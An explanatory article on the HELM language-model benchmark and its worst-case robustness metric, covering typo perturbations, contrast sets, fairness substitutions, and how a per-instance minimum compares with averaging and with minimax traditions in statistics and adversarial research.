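# HELM and its worst-case measure of language-model robustness

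## What is HELM, and what does it measure?

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) is a benchmark for language models, together with the software that runs it. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released it in November 2022, after about fifty people had worked on it for a year. HELM reports up to seven measures per task, while most benchmarks of that time reported only one, usually accuracy. One of the seven is robustness, which measures how well a model's answers hold up when a question contains typos or lacks capital letters. For each test item, the robustness score counts only the model's lowest score across the original and altered versions. HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, so its leaderboards are now a historical record.

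A language model is a program that takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text (the completion). It does this by assigning probabilities to what might come next, which it learned from an enormous amount of writing. Because people can phrase almost any task as text, a single model can answer exam questions, summarize news stories and sort customer complaints. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a scoring rule. You can compare two models by running them on the same benchmark under the same conditions.

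In 2022 that comparison was mostly impossible. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the published tests of more than 40 models and found 405 datasets in use. The average model had results on 17.9%, or about three, of HELM's 16 core scenarios (roughly, use cases). That is a generous count, because it includes every later paper that had tested the model under any conditions. Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no datasets in common in their developers' own papers. Several other models, including Yandex's YaLM, seemed to have no public results.

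Even scores on the same dataset were not always comparable. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most likely ending to a short passage, some developers reported scores after fine-tuning (extra training on the task), while others reported scores from prompting alone.

The gap also mattered outside research. *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), gives the example of a moderation tool that cannot tell an offensive use of a word from a satirical one, and so censors people in marginalized communities. Anyone buying or regulating such a tool needs to know how the candidate models compare, but has very little basis for comparison when developers each pick their own benchmarks.

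### From a test question to a score

A scenario is a use case expressed as a list of test instances, each with an input text and one or more reference answers. Liang and colleagues' running example comes from MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an existing collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One anatomy instance asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The references are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis, with homeostasis marked as correct.

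A raw language model only continues text, so HELM needs a procedure, called adaptation, to make it answer anatomy questions. HELM uses few-shot prompting, which means showing the model a few solved examples before the new question. The anatomy prompt opens with a line introducing "multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy". Up to five solved questions follow, each with lettered options and the letter of the right answer. The homeostasis question comes last in the same layout, with options A to D, and the prompt ends after the word "Answer:".

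The natural continuation is a single letter. HELM limits the model to one token (a word or a piece of a word) and sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so the model returns its most probable answer. The instance scores 1 if that answer is D and 0 otherwise. This rule, called exact match, is a metric, which is a formula that turns completions and their probabilities into a measure of some quality. The average score over all the anatomy instances is the standard accuracy. Liang and colleagues give illustrative figures of 0.571 for plain exact match, 0.551 under the robustness alterations, and 0.524 under the fairness alterations.

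Some details of the procedure affect how far to trust HELM's scores. Every instance in a scenario gets the same solved examples, to imitate a user who has only five. An unlucky set can lower the score for the whole scenario, so HELM repeats each evaluation with three random draws of examples. It also caps most test sets at 1,000 instances. Liang and colleagues treat a prompt as something a user types, so they deliberately kept the prompts plain and did not search for the wording that suits each model best, though they acknowledge that more sophisticated prompting would get stronger results.

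An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing how the questions were presented, because the choice of procedure can affect the score more than the choice of model does. OPT, a large open model from Meta, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible ending was put in a separate prompt and the most probable one was taken as the model's answer. When all four endings appeared in one prompt as lettered options, the same model scored 30.2%, barely better than guessing.

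### Three commitments, and what they cost

In *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post that announced HELM, Bommasani, Liang and Lee call the evaluation "holistic" because it commits to covering a broad range while stating openly what is missing, using several metrics for each scenario, and testing every model under standard conditions.

For coverage, the team mapped out possible scenarios before picking datasets. Each scenario has a task, a language and a domain (what kind of text it is, who wrote it and when). The team chose 16 core scenarios, all in English, covering six tasks that users encounter directly.

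| Task | Core scenarios | Main accuracy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with and without a source passage), NarrativeQA, QuAC | F1: partial credit for words shared with the reference |
| Question answering | BoolQ | Quasi-exact match: ignores capitals, punctuation and articles |
| Question answering | HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Exact match |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (regular and TREC versions) | Ranking scores that reward relevant passages near the top |
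| Summarization | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | ROUGE-2: overlap in pairs of adjacent words |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | Quasi-exact match |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | Quasi-exact match |
| Other text classification | RAFT | Quasi-exact match |

HELM also has 26 targeted scenarios that isolate particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, reproducing copyrighted text and writing disinformation. Across the two groups, 21 scenarios had not previously been used in mainstream testing of language models.

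Liang and colleagues give a long list of what HELM leaves out, including languages other than English, medical and financial text, customer service, and speakers' age and social class. They could not get access to some prominent models, including Google's PaLM. They also covered tasks and domains separately instead of in every combination, which saves a great deal of work but can hide cases where the two interact. They give the example of detecting toxicity in text by marginalized authors.

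HELM has 16 core scenarios and seven metrics, which make 112 possible pairs, and it measures 98 of them. Eight of the 14 missing pairs are bias and toxicity on the four scenarios scored by exact match, where the model only picks an option and writes nothing that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness on the two summarization scenarios. The team doubted that robustness and fairness scores would be valid there, because it is hard to specify how a reference summary should change when the article changes.

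HELM tested models under standard conditions and raised the average share of core scenarios covered for each model from 17.9% to 96.0%. Technical faults prevented the remaining tests; for instance, some models did not return the probabilities that certain scenarios require. But the same conditions do not suit every model equally. T0++ was designed to work without solved examples, but HELM gave it five, as it did the other models. A standard prompt also cannot correct for contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test items. Most developers had not published their training data, so Liang and colleagues could only flag the cases they knew of.

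Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organizations. Ten were open (anyone could download them), 17 were available only through an online interface, and the owners of the other three gave the team special access. The 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, used 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens. Testing the commercial models cost $38,001, and testing the open ones took about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time. AI21 Labs' largest model cost $10,926 to test, compared with $169 for OpenAI's small model ada. Because of the cost, the team used only three draws of examples. They warn that, with so few draws and a cap on instances, some of the differences they report may not be statistically significant.

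### The seven metrics

To decide what to measure, the team read the calls for papers of the main AI conferences and listed every quality that researchers there study in a system, 32 in all. They kept those they could measure with only black-box access (text in, text and probabilities out) and without assumptions about how developers built the model or about the product or society around it. Those excluded include interpretability, which requires a look inside the model; privacy, which depends on the training data; and user experience, which depends on the setting. The seven that remained were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

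So the list reflects what an outsider can measure on any model, not necessarily what matters most, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The conditions do make robustness practical to test, because anyone who can send a model a question can also send it the same question with a typo.

Accuracy is the average score on the unaltered instances, using the measure the table lists for each scenario. This average can be high even when a small group of users gets poor answers.

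Calibration concerns whether a model's confidence matches its record. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences as toxic with probability 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. HELM sorts the model's predictions by confidence into ten bins of equal size and computes the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{n_i}{n}\,\lvert \hat p_i-\hat a_i\rvert ,$$

where $n_i/n$ is the share of predictions in bin $i$, $\hat p_i$ the average confidence there and $\hat a_i$ the share of correct answers. A bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7 has a gap of 0.2. Zero is perfect. HELM also reports accuracy on the tenth of instances where the model is most confident, which shows whether it can at least tell its easy questions from its hard ones.

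HELM measures robustness by taking a model's lowest score on each instance across the original and altered versions, then averaging these scores over all instances. For most scenarios, the alterations imitate careless typing without changing the meaning. For two scenarios, BoolQ and IMDB, HELM also uses items that people have edited to change the right answer.

HELM uses two methods to measure fairness, meaning whether a model's accuracy depends on who is speaking or who the text is about. The first, like the robustness measure, alters the input and takes the worst-case result. It replaces Standard American English words with African American English equivalents, or changes names and gendered terms. The second compares accuracy between groups directly. This second method can detect differences that word swaps cannot, because real text from two groups differs in more than a few words, but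 few datasets have the group labels it requires.

HELM measures bias in the text a model writes, regardless of whether its answers are correct. The metric counts words associated with different groups and measures how far their proportions are from an even split. If a model's completions contain five male terms and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7. Each is 0.214 from one half, so the bias score is 0.214. To detect stereotypes, a second version counts these words only in completions that mention a given profession. These counts are crude, and Liang and colleagues concede that nobody has properly checked whether they capture social bias.

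Toxicity is the share of completions that an automatic classifier, the Perspective API, rates as toxic with a probability of at least 0.5. The team chose this classifier over newer and possibly better ones because other researchers had already documented its flaws at length.

Efficiency covers the energy used and carbon dioxide emitted in training a model, and the time the model takes to answer. HELM gives two estimates of answering time. One is for the provider's own service, with the delays from busy servers removed. The other is for standard hardware, which allows a fairer comparison between models but requires a published architecture. The training figures are an exception to the black-box rule because they rely on what developers disclose, and some models have no estimate.

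### Mean win rate

HELM reports seven metrics on 16 scenarios, which produces a large table for every model. Liang and colleagues don't combine these results into one overall score because, they argue, no single weighting would suit everyone. A company that puts a model on a phone, for example, will care about speed more than most. They do rank the models within each metric, using the mean win rate.

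A model's mean win rate on a metric such as accuracy is the share of other models it beats on each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. A model that comes first on every scenario scores 1.0, and one that scores 0.5 is as likely to lose as to win against a random opponent on a random scenario. In the 2022 results, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons on accuracy.

In an invented example with two scenarios, models A, B and C are compared first, and then model D replaces C.

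| Model | Accuracy, scenario 1 | Accuracy, scenario 2 | Win rate in group A, B, C | Win rate in group A, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.25 | – |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | – | 0.25 |

In the first group, A beats both rivals on scenario 1 (a share of 1.0) and only C on scenario 2 (0.5), for an average of 0.75. B loses to both on scenario 1 and beats both on scenario 2, for an average of 0.50. Replacing C with D reverses the ranking of A and B, even though their answers stay the same. A still beats both rivals on scenario 1 but now loses to both on scenario 2, so its average drops to 0.50. B now beats D on scenario 1 and still beats both rivals on scenario 2, so its average rises to 0.75.

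A model's win rate therefore has meaning only relative to the models it is compared with. It also ignores margins, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.30. A model can have a low win rate despite being nearly as accurate as the rest, or a high one because the others are weak. Win rates are hard to compare across versions of HELM because the set of models kept changing. The November 2022 paper compares 30 models, while Stanford HAI counted 34 in February 2023. To see whether a model improved between two versions of the leaderboard, a reader has to check its scores on the individual scenarios.

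## How does HELM turn altered inputs into a robustness score?

Liang and colleagues write the robustness score, which averages a model's lowest score on each instance, as

$$\text{Robustness}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{j}\; m\big(\text{model}(T_j(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

In the formula, $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the scenario's $n$ instances, and $y_i$ stands for its reference answers. Each transformation $T_1,\dots,T_k$ is a rule that turns an instance into another version of itself, so $T_j(x_i)$ is instance $i$ after rule $j$. HELM puts this version into its usual prompt, and $\text{model}(T_j(x_i))$ is the resulting completion. The function $m$ scores that completion with the scenario's ordinary accuracy measure, such as exact match. For each instance, $\min_j$ picks the lowest of the $k$ scores, and the sum and the factor $1/n$ average these lowest scores over the scenario.

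HELM takes the model's minimum score across the versions of each instance, so it may count one question in its original form and the next in its altered form.

A question can have several acceptable answers. According to *Metrics*, a page of HELM's software documentation from Stanford CRFM, the center that built HELM, the software compares the model's completion with each correct reference and keeps the highest score. If a question accepts both "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", a model loses no points for giving the short form for the original question and the long form for the misspelled one. The robustness score requires the model to be correct on every version, but the wording of its answers can vary.

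When answers are simply right or wrong, each score is 0 or 1, and the minimum across a question's versions is 1 only if the model answers all of them correctly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two versions, and gets 80 of the originals and 75 of the altered ones right. Its robustness is the share of questions it got right in both versions, which can't be calculated from those totals alone. If it got 70 right both times, its robustness is 0.70, lower than its accuracy on either version. With the same totals, robustness could be anywhere from 0.55, if the model got every question right in at least one version, to 0.75, if it also got the original right for every altered question it answered correctly.

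Graded measures work the same way, except that the minimum can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the regular MS MARCO scenario, the model ranks passages by how well they answer a query. Its score is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. If the first relevant passage ranks second for the original query (0.5) and fifth for the altered one (0.2), the query contributes the lower score, 0.2.

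### Why robustness cannot exceed accuracy

HELM takes the model's minimum score on each instance across a set of transformations that always includes the identity transformation, which leaves the instance unchanged. The robustness score is therefore never higher than the standard accuracy, and the two are equal only if the model never does worse on an altered version than on the original.

In the example with 100 questions, the model's answers to ten went from right to wrong when the wording changed, which accounts for the whole gap between its accuracy of 0.80 and its robustness of 0.70. Its answers to another five went from wrong to right, but these don't raise the robustness score because the model still failed on the original wording.

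The bound makes the robustness score hard to interpret without the accuracy. A model that answers 30% of the original questions correctly cannot score above 0.30 on robustness, even if typos never change its answers.

### What HELM does to a question

The typing changes test invariance: the meaning stays the same, so the correct answer should too. Liang and colleagues adapted many of their rules from NL-Augmenter, an existing collection of text transformations. The recipe for the core experiments has four steps:

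1. Put the whole instance in lower case.
2. Replace full forms with contractions from a fixed list, such as "it is" with "it's".
3. Try to misspell each word with probability 0.1.
4. Replace each space with one, two or three spaces, at random.

An invented question might go through the recipe like this.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Original | Why does the Moon turn red when it is in shadow? |
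| Lower case | why does the moon turn red when it is in shadow? |
| Contraction | why does the moon turn red when it's in shadow? |
| Misspelling | why does teh moon turn red when it's in shadow? |
| Spaces (each dot is one space) | why··does·teh···moon·turn··red·when·it's···in·shadow? |

The misspellings come from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, which gives the correct word for each error. The team reversed the list so that the software can look up a correct word and find its common misspellings, and added plurals. Each word with a listed misspelling has a 10% chance of being changed, and other words keep their spelling, so fewer than one word in ten ends up misspelled. If a question contains four words with a listed misspelling, the chance that at least one changes is $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%. Many short questions will therefore reach the model with odd spacing and no capitals but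 no spelling mistakes, while a long film review will usually contain several.

Liang and colleagues give the range of spaces as one to three, but Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, the documentation page for these rules, gives it as zero to three and notes that this can merge words. If the documentation is right, the question could also contain "themoon", which is a harsher test than the one in the paper.

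Suppose the example's reference answer is "sunlight bending through our atmosphere" and the scenario uses F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and reference. The model answers the original question with "sunlight passing through our atmosphere". Four words match, so F1 is $2\times4/(5+5)=0.8$. It answers the altered question with "dust floating in our atmosphere", which shares two words with the reference and gets $2\times2/(5+5)=0.4$. The question contributes 0.8 to the standard accuracy and $\min(0.8,\,0.4)=0.4$ to the robustness score, before HELM divides by $n$.

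The second answer is wrong but still gets 0.4 because it contains "our atmosphere". The minimum depends on the measure used to score each answer, and F1 can give credit for a wrong answer or take points from a correct one that uses different words.

HELM's software also contains harsher rules outside the core set. One inserts filler words, one replaces letters with those on neighboring keys, and one replaces words with synonyms. In the documentation's example, the synonym rule turns "This was a good movie, would watch again" into "This was a dependable movie, would determine again". An error on that sentence is weak evidence of a flaw in the model, because the rule has damaged the meaning. Changes to case and spacing are much less likely to damage it.

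### How many versions does each instance have?

The worst-case score in HELM's core experiments appears to cover only two versions of each instance, the original and one altered copy that combines all four changes, although the formula allows any number of transformations.

Liang and colleagues say they combined the changes, instead of testing every model on each one separately, to keep the evaluation affordable. The software also combines them, in a rule called MildMixPerturbation, which Stanford CRFM describes as the "canonical robustness perturbation". It lists the rule's four parts as contractions, lower case, misspellings with probability 0.1 and altered spacing.

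According to Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure*, a researcher lists such rules for a run, and the software adds an altered copy of each test instance for each rule. In the sample configuration, it also keeps the originals. It cannot apply several listed rules in sequence to the same copy, which would explain why the team packaged the four changes as a single rule. The page is marked as out of date, but it matches the paper on this point.

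The main evidence that the robustness score used more than one altered copy of each instance comes from a year later. In *HELM Lite*, the announcement of a smaller successor benchmark, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) wrote that the original HELM altered instances "multiple times to measure robustness and fairness". This covers both metrics together, and fairness has several substitution rules of its own, so an instance could easily have several altered copies while the robustness score used only one. Readers can count the copies in a particular run because HELM's raw results are in a public storage bucket, as Stanford CRFM's *Downloading Raw Results* explains.

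With two versions, the formula becomes

$$\text{Robustness}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big\{m(\text{model}(x_i),y_i),\;m(\text{model}(T(x_i)),y_i)\big\},$$

where $T$ is the combined alteration. So the "worst case" is the lower of two scores. If the model fails on the altered copy, the score cannot show whether the misspelling, the missing capitals or something else was responsible. Testing the four changes separately would have answered that question, but it would have taken five queries per instance instead of two.

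HELM's "worst case" is much weaker than the one in research on adversarial attacks, where an attacker keeps adjusting the input in response to the model's answers until the model fails. Liang and colleagues considered measuring that kind of robustness but decided it would take too many queries. They call what they measure local robustness because the altered versions all stay close to the original instance.

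The rest of the prompt may also affect how much a model's performance drops. The sample configuration in the documentation alters the test instances but not the training instances, which supply the solved examples. If the 2022 runs used the same setting, the prompt for an altered question contained up to five unaltered examples. This is slightly unrealistic, since a careless typist would presumably make mistakes in the examples too.

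### Edits that change the correct answer

A model that always answers "no", whatever the question, will get full marks on an invariance test whenever "no" is correct, because typos never change its answer. HELM therefore also tests equivariance, which is whether the model's answer changes appropriately when an edit changes the meaning.

Software can add typos to any text, but it is much harder to write a general rule that changes a text's meaning and works out the new correct answer. Liang and colleagues therefore used Contrast Sets, a 2020 collection in which dataset creators edited their own test items. Of HELM's core scenarios, only BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative) appear in it. HELM excludes the BoolQ edits that leave the answer unchanged.

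Stanford CRFM gives one example from BoolQ and one from IMDB. The BoolQ passage is about the film *The Fate of the Furious* and says that the ninth and tenth films in the series are still to come. The original question asks whether it is the last movie, and the answer is no. The edited question asks whether it is the first of multiple movies, and the reference answer becomes yes, which is debatable because the passage implies that this film is the eighth. In the IMDB example, a reviewer's complaint that a film fails to connect with its audience becomes praise for its "deep connection" with them, and the label changes from negative to positive.

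The printed formula doesn't quite fit these cases. It compares every version with the same $y_i$, the reference answer to the original instance. Taken literally, it would mark "yes" as wrong for the edited BoolQ question. A model that answered both versions correctly would get $\min(1,0)=0$, while one that missed the edit and answered "no" twice would get 1. The formula has to be read with a separate reference for each version:

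$$\min_{j}\; m\big(\text{model}(T_j(x_i)),\,y_{ij}\big),$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the correct answer to version $j$ of instance $i$. This is almost certainly what Liang and colleagues meant. When they introduce $m$, they write it as a function of the completion and the instance, so the reference answers belong to whichever instance the model has just answered. The documentation also lists a new answer with each edited question.

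Under this reading, a model that always answers "no" gets 0 on every such pair, because one of the two correct answers must be "yes". A model that guesses at random, independently each time, gets a single yes-or-no question right half the time but both questions in a pair only a quarter of the time. A score of 0.5 would therefore be no better than chance for standard accuracy on BoolQ, but well above chance on the contrast pairs.

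Liang and colleagues use the same formula for invariance and equivariance but list the two separately in showing which scenarios each metric covers. This suggests that HELM computes two scores each for BoolQ and IMDB, one with the typing changes and one with the contrast sets, instead of taking a single minimum across both.

### Which scenarios have a robustness score?

HELM computes the typing-based score for 14 of its 16 core scenarios, covering question answering, information retrieval and text classification.

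| Scenarios | Typing changes | Contrast sets | Fairness substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, IMDB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The other 12 core scenarios in question answering, retrieval and classification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summarization (CNN/DailyMail, XSUM) | No | No | No |
| Language modeling (targeted scenarios such as The Pile) | No | No | No |

HELM leaves summarization out of its robustness score because it is hard to specify the right summary of an altered article. If a news article is entirely in lower case, for example, it is unclear whether a good summary should restore the capitals or stay in lower case.

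Language modeling is an even clearer case because these scenarios measure how well a model predicts a given text, so the text is both the input and the correct answer. A typo changes what the model has to predict, and even an excellent model should assign "teh" a lower probability than "the". The formula would also need reversing. It takes the lowest $m$ as the worst result, but HELM scores language modeling in bits per byte, where lower is better, so the minimum would select the model's best result.

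### The same minimum, used for fairness

HELM's substitution-based fairness score uses the same calculation with different transformations. HELM also reports accuracy on the altered instances for each group, so readers can see which substitution caused a drop.

There are five kinds of substitution. The dialect rule replaces words with African American English equivalents from a published list. Two rules change gender, one by swapping pronouns and the other by swapping words such as "grandfather" and "grandmother". The last two replace first names with names associated with another race or gender, and last names with names associated with another race.

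Suppose a model gets an F1 of 0.9 on an original question, 0.7 after the dialect substitution, 0.9 after the gender substitution and 0.8 after a change of name. The question contributes 0.7, the lowest of the four scores, to the fairness score.

These rules differ from the typing recipe in two ways. First, HELM changes the reference answer along with the question, so if "he" becomes "she" in the question, it also does in the answer. This is another reason to read $y_i$ as $y_{ij}$. Second, the substitutions are deterministic wherever possible. The software replaces every word for which it has a dialect equivalent, whereas it misspells only some of the words it could.

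Liang and colleagues do not think that replacing words simulates African American English well. They also consider it unrealistic to replace every possible word, since real speakers mix forms. They add that the pronoun rule does not track who each pronoun refers to, so it can change the wrong one in a sentence about two people.

The name lists rely on American population statistics. The link between a name and a group also changes with time, immigration and politics, so a list may fit older texts badly. The last-name lists handle name changes through marriage poorly, and Liang and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming people marry within their own race.

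They expect the substitutions to overestimate the differences between groups, and they prefer this to underestimating them because they want to draw attention to possible unfairness. Replacing every word on the list probably does exaggerate the effect, and the model may also do worse because nobody speaks the resulting mixture. But word swaps keep the original grammar and subject matter, so they could also underestimate the differences. A small drop in this score is therefore weak evidence that a model serves speakers of the dialect equally well.

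## Why take the minimum and not the average?

Liang and colleagues use the minimum because a model can then get a high score only if it does well on every version of a question. With an average, right answers to clean questions could make up for wrong answers to misspelled ones. The researchers wanted a score closer to how models perform in practice, where small flaws such as typos make most systems much less accurate.

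Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The alterations keep the meaning, so the correct answer stays the same.
2. Users produce such alterations without intending to.
3. A model that understands a question will answer all its versions equally well.

If all three are true, a model that answers the clean question correctly and the misspelled one wrongly has a fault that users will run into. But this doesn't justify taking the minimum over the average, because the average also falls when the model gets the misspelled question wrong, though by less. Preferring the minimum requires a fourth premise, that a model deserves credit for a question only if it answers correctly however the user types it.

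### The same answers scored in three ways

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in three versions, and 1 marks a correct answer.

| Question | Original | Lower case | Misspelled | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

The model gets nine of the 12 answers right, so its average is 75%. Its per-dataset minimum, the lowest of the averages for the three versions, is also 75%. HELM uses the per-instance minimum, which is 25% because the model gets only the first of the four questions right in all three versions.

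The three rules always come out in this order. If $s_{ij}$ is the score on version $j$ of instance $i$, with $n$ instances and $k$ versions, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_j s_{ij}\;\le\;\min_j\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}s_{ij}\;\le\;\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}.$$

On any one version, the model's score for each instance is at least its lowest score for that instance across all versions. Every version's average, including the lowest, is therefore at least the average of these per-instance minimums. The lowest version average, or per-dataset minimum, can't exceed the mean of all the version averages. The per-dataset minimum equals the average of the per-instance minimums when the same version gives the lowest score on every instance. It equals the mean across versions when the model does equally well on all of them.

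To see what each rule can detect, compare the model above (A) with two others that also get nine answers right.

| Model | Where the nine correct answers fall | Average | Per-dataset minimum | Per-instance minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | As in the table above | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| B | Three questions right in every version, the fourth always wrong | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| C | All questions right in the original and lower case, only one right when misspelled | 75% | 25% | 25% |

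Models A, B and C have the same average score. The per-dataset minimum is lower for C, which has trouble with one particular alteration, but it is the same for A and B. The per-instance minimum differs between A and B, but it is the same for A and C.

Each rule also gives the accuracy for a different kind of user. The average is the expected accuracy for someone whose typing varies at random, with all three versions equally likely. The per-dataset minimum is the accuracy for someone who always types in the style that the model handles worst. The per-instance minimum, which HELM uses, is the accuracy for someone who happens to type each question in a version that the model gets wrong, if there is one. Hardly anyone would do that, so HELM's score is a poor forecast of one person's experience. It makes more sense as the share of questions that the model answers correctly for everyone, when many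 people ask each question and between them type every version.

### Where the idea came from

Abraham Wald introduced to statistics the habit of judging a choice by its worst outcome. According to *Abraham Wald*, a University of St Andrews biography, in a 1939 paper he treated estimation and hypothesis testing as special cases of one general decision problem and defined minimax rules for solving it. A statistician must choose a rule for acting on data without knowing the true state of the world. Each rule has a risk, or expected loss, in each possible state. A minimax rule has the smallest possible maximum risk.

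Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, connected this to zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The statistician chooses a rule as if an opponent will see it and then pick the state in which it does worst. Wald also covered the simplest kind of loss, 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, which is exact match with the 0 and 1 swapped. Another biographical account from the University of St Andrews mentions a disagreement over how much the minimax idea owed to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann, the founder of game theory.

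Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same reasoning to neural networks that classify images, and traced their formula back to Wald. They were concerned with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed so slightly that people barely notice, but that make the network give a wrong answer. They proposed training the network to solve

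$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's adjustable parameters and $L$ the loss. For each image, the inner maximum finds the change $\delta$, from a set $S$ of allowed changes, that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of these highest losses as small as possible.

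HELM uses only the inner part because it tests models and does not train them. If the loss is one minus the score, the largest loss over the versions of a question is one minus the lowest score. The average of these largest losses over all questions is one minus HELM's robustness score.

Wald averages before looking for the worst case, whereas HELM does the reverse. Wald's risk is already an expected loss, so looking for the state with the worst risk corresponds to taking the per-dataset minimum. Mądry and colleagues find the worst change to each image and then average, which corresponds to HELM's per-instance minimum. Their order makes sense against an attacker, who can choose a different change for every image, but nobody chooses typos to defeat a model. Wald's theory therefore supports preparing for the worst in general, but it gives no reason to prefer HELM's minimum to the per-dataset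 one.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) brought worst-case testing closer to everyday use by rotating and shifting images slightly, as happens when someone holds a camera at an angle. Their worst-of-$k$ test draws $k$ random combinations of rotation and shift for each image and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. They concluded that worst-case failures matter outside security too, because ordinary changes cause them and a few random tries are enough to find them. Their co-author Dimitris Tsipras also worked with Mądry on the 2017 training method and was later a major contributor to HELM. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) measured accuracy on the worst transformation of each image within a small set, which is almost exactly HELM's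 rule applied to images.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted similar tests from software engineering for language systems. Their method, CheckList, tests a system by its behavior alone. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping two neighboring letters, and count how often the prediction changes. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, in which programmers check how a program's outputs relate to each other when they don't know the correct output.

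Two research models had to decide whether pairs of questions on the website Quora were duplicates. They were about 91% accurate on the standard test set, but swapping a single pair of letters changed 18.2% of one model's predictions and 12.0% of the other's. Five sentiment classifiers, three of them commercial products, failed the same letter-swap test at rates of 3.8% to 10.4%.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes CheckList's invariance tests, which don't require correct answers, but scores zero on HELM's worst-case measure. Because HELM's score combines correctness and consistency, it is more useful for choosing a model but harder to interpret as a sign of how consistent the model is.

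The all-or-nothing rule also appears in work on contrast sets, the hand-edited items that HELM uses for BoolQ and IMDB. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) count a model as consistent on a set only if it gets every item right. They wanted to expose shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" almost never appears in examples where the answer is yes, so a model can exploit the word without understanding the sentences. If an edit keeps the word but changes the correct answer, a model that relies on the word can't get both versions right.

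When the correct answer changes between two versions of an input, a model that ignores the change gets at most one of them right. If it gets one right, an average gives it half credit, while the minimum gives it none. This is a stronger reason to take the minimum than any in the argument about typos. Typos don't change the correct answer, so a model doesn't earn half credit by ignoring them.

### The case for an average

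Research on image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, went the other way. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined a classifier's corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

which is the probability that the classifier $f$ labels a corrupted image $c(x)$ correctly, averaged over corruptions $c$ according to how often they occur in the real world. They contrasted this with adversarial robustness, which measures performance under the worst small change, tailored to the classifier. They also pointed to speech recognition, where researchers pay more attention to street noise and background chatter than to malicious audio, because ordinary noise is everywhere and still causes errors.

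The ImageNet-C benchmark has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For each type, a classifier's score is its total errors divided by those of AlexNet, an older network. The overall score is the average of the 15 results. ResNet-50, a stronger network, made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changes in brightness and 89% as many under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. Its average was 76.7%. A worst-case score would have been 89% and would not have shown how much better ResNet-50 did on the other corruptions.

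The definition requires weighting by real-world frequency, but the benchmark weights all 15 types equally. Frosted glass is presumably rarer in photographs than a change in brightness, so even this average is only a rough estimate of what users would experience.

An average also depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes this criticism and proposes measuring overlap, or how closely robustness to one corruption is related to robustness to another. ImageNet-C has four kinds of blur. If they overlap heavily, its average counts much the same ability four times. A minimum is less affected because a near-copy of an existing version rarely changes the lowest score. However, adding a single harsh version can lower the minimum on many items, while an average over 15 versions would change little.

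### When does each rule fit?

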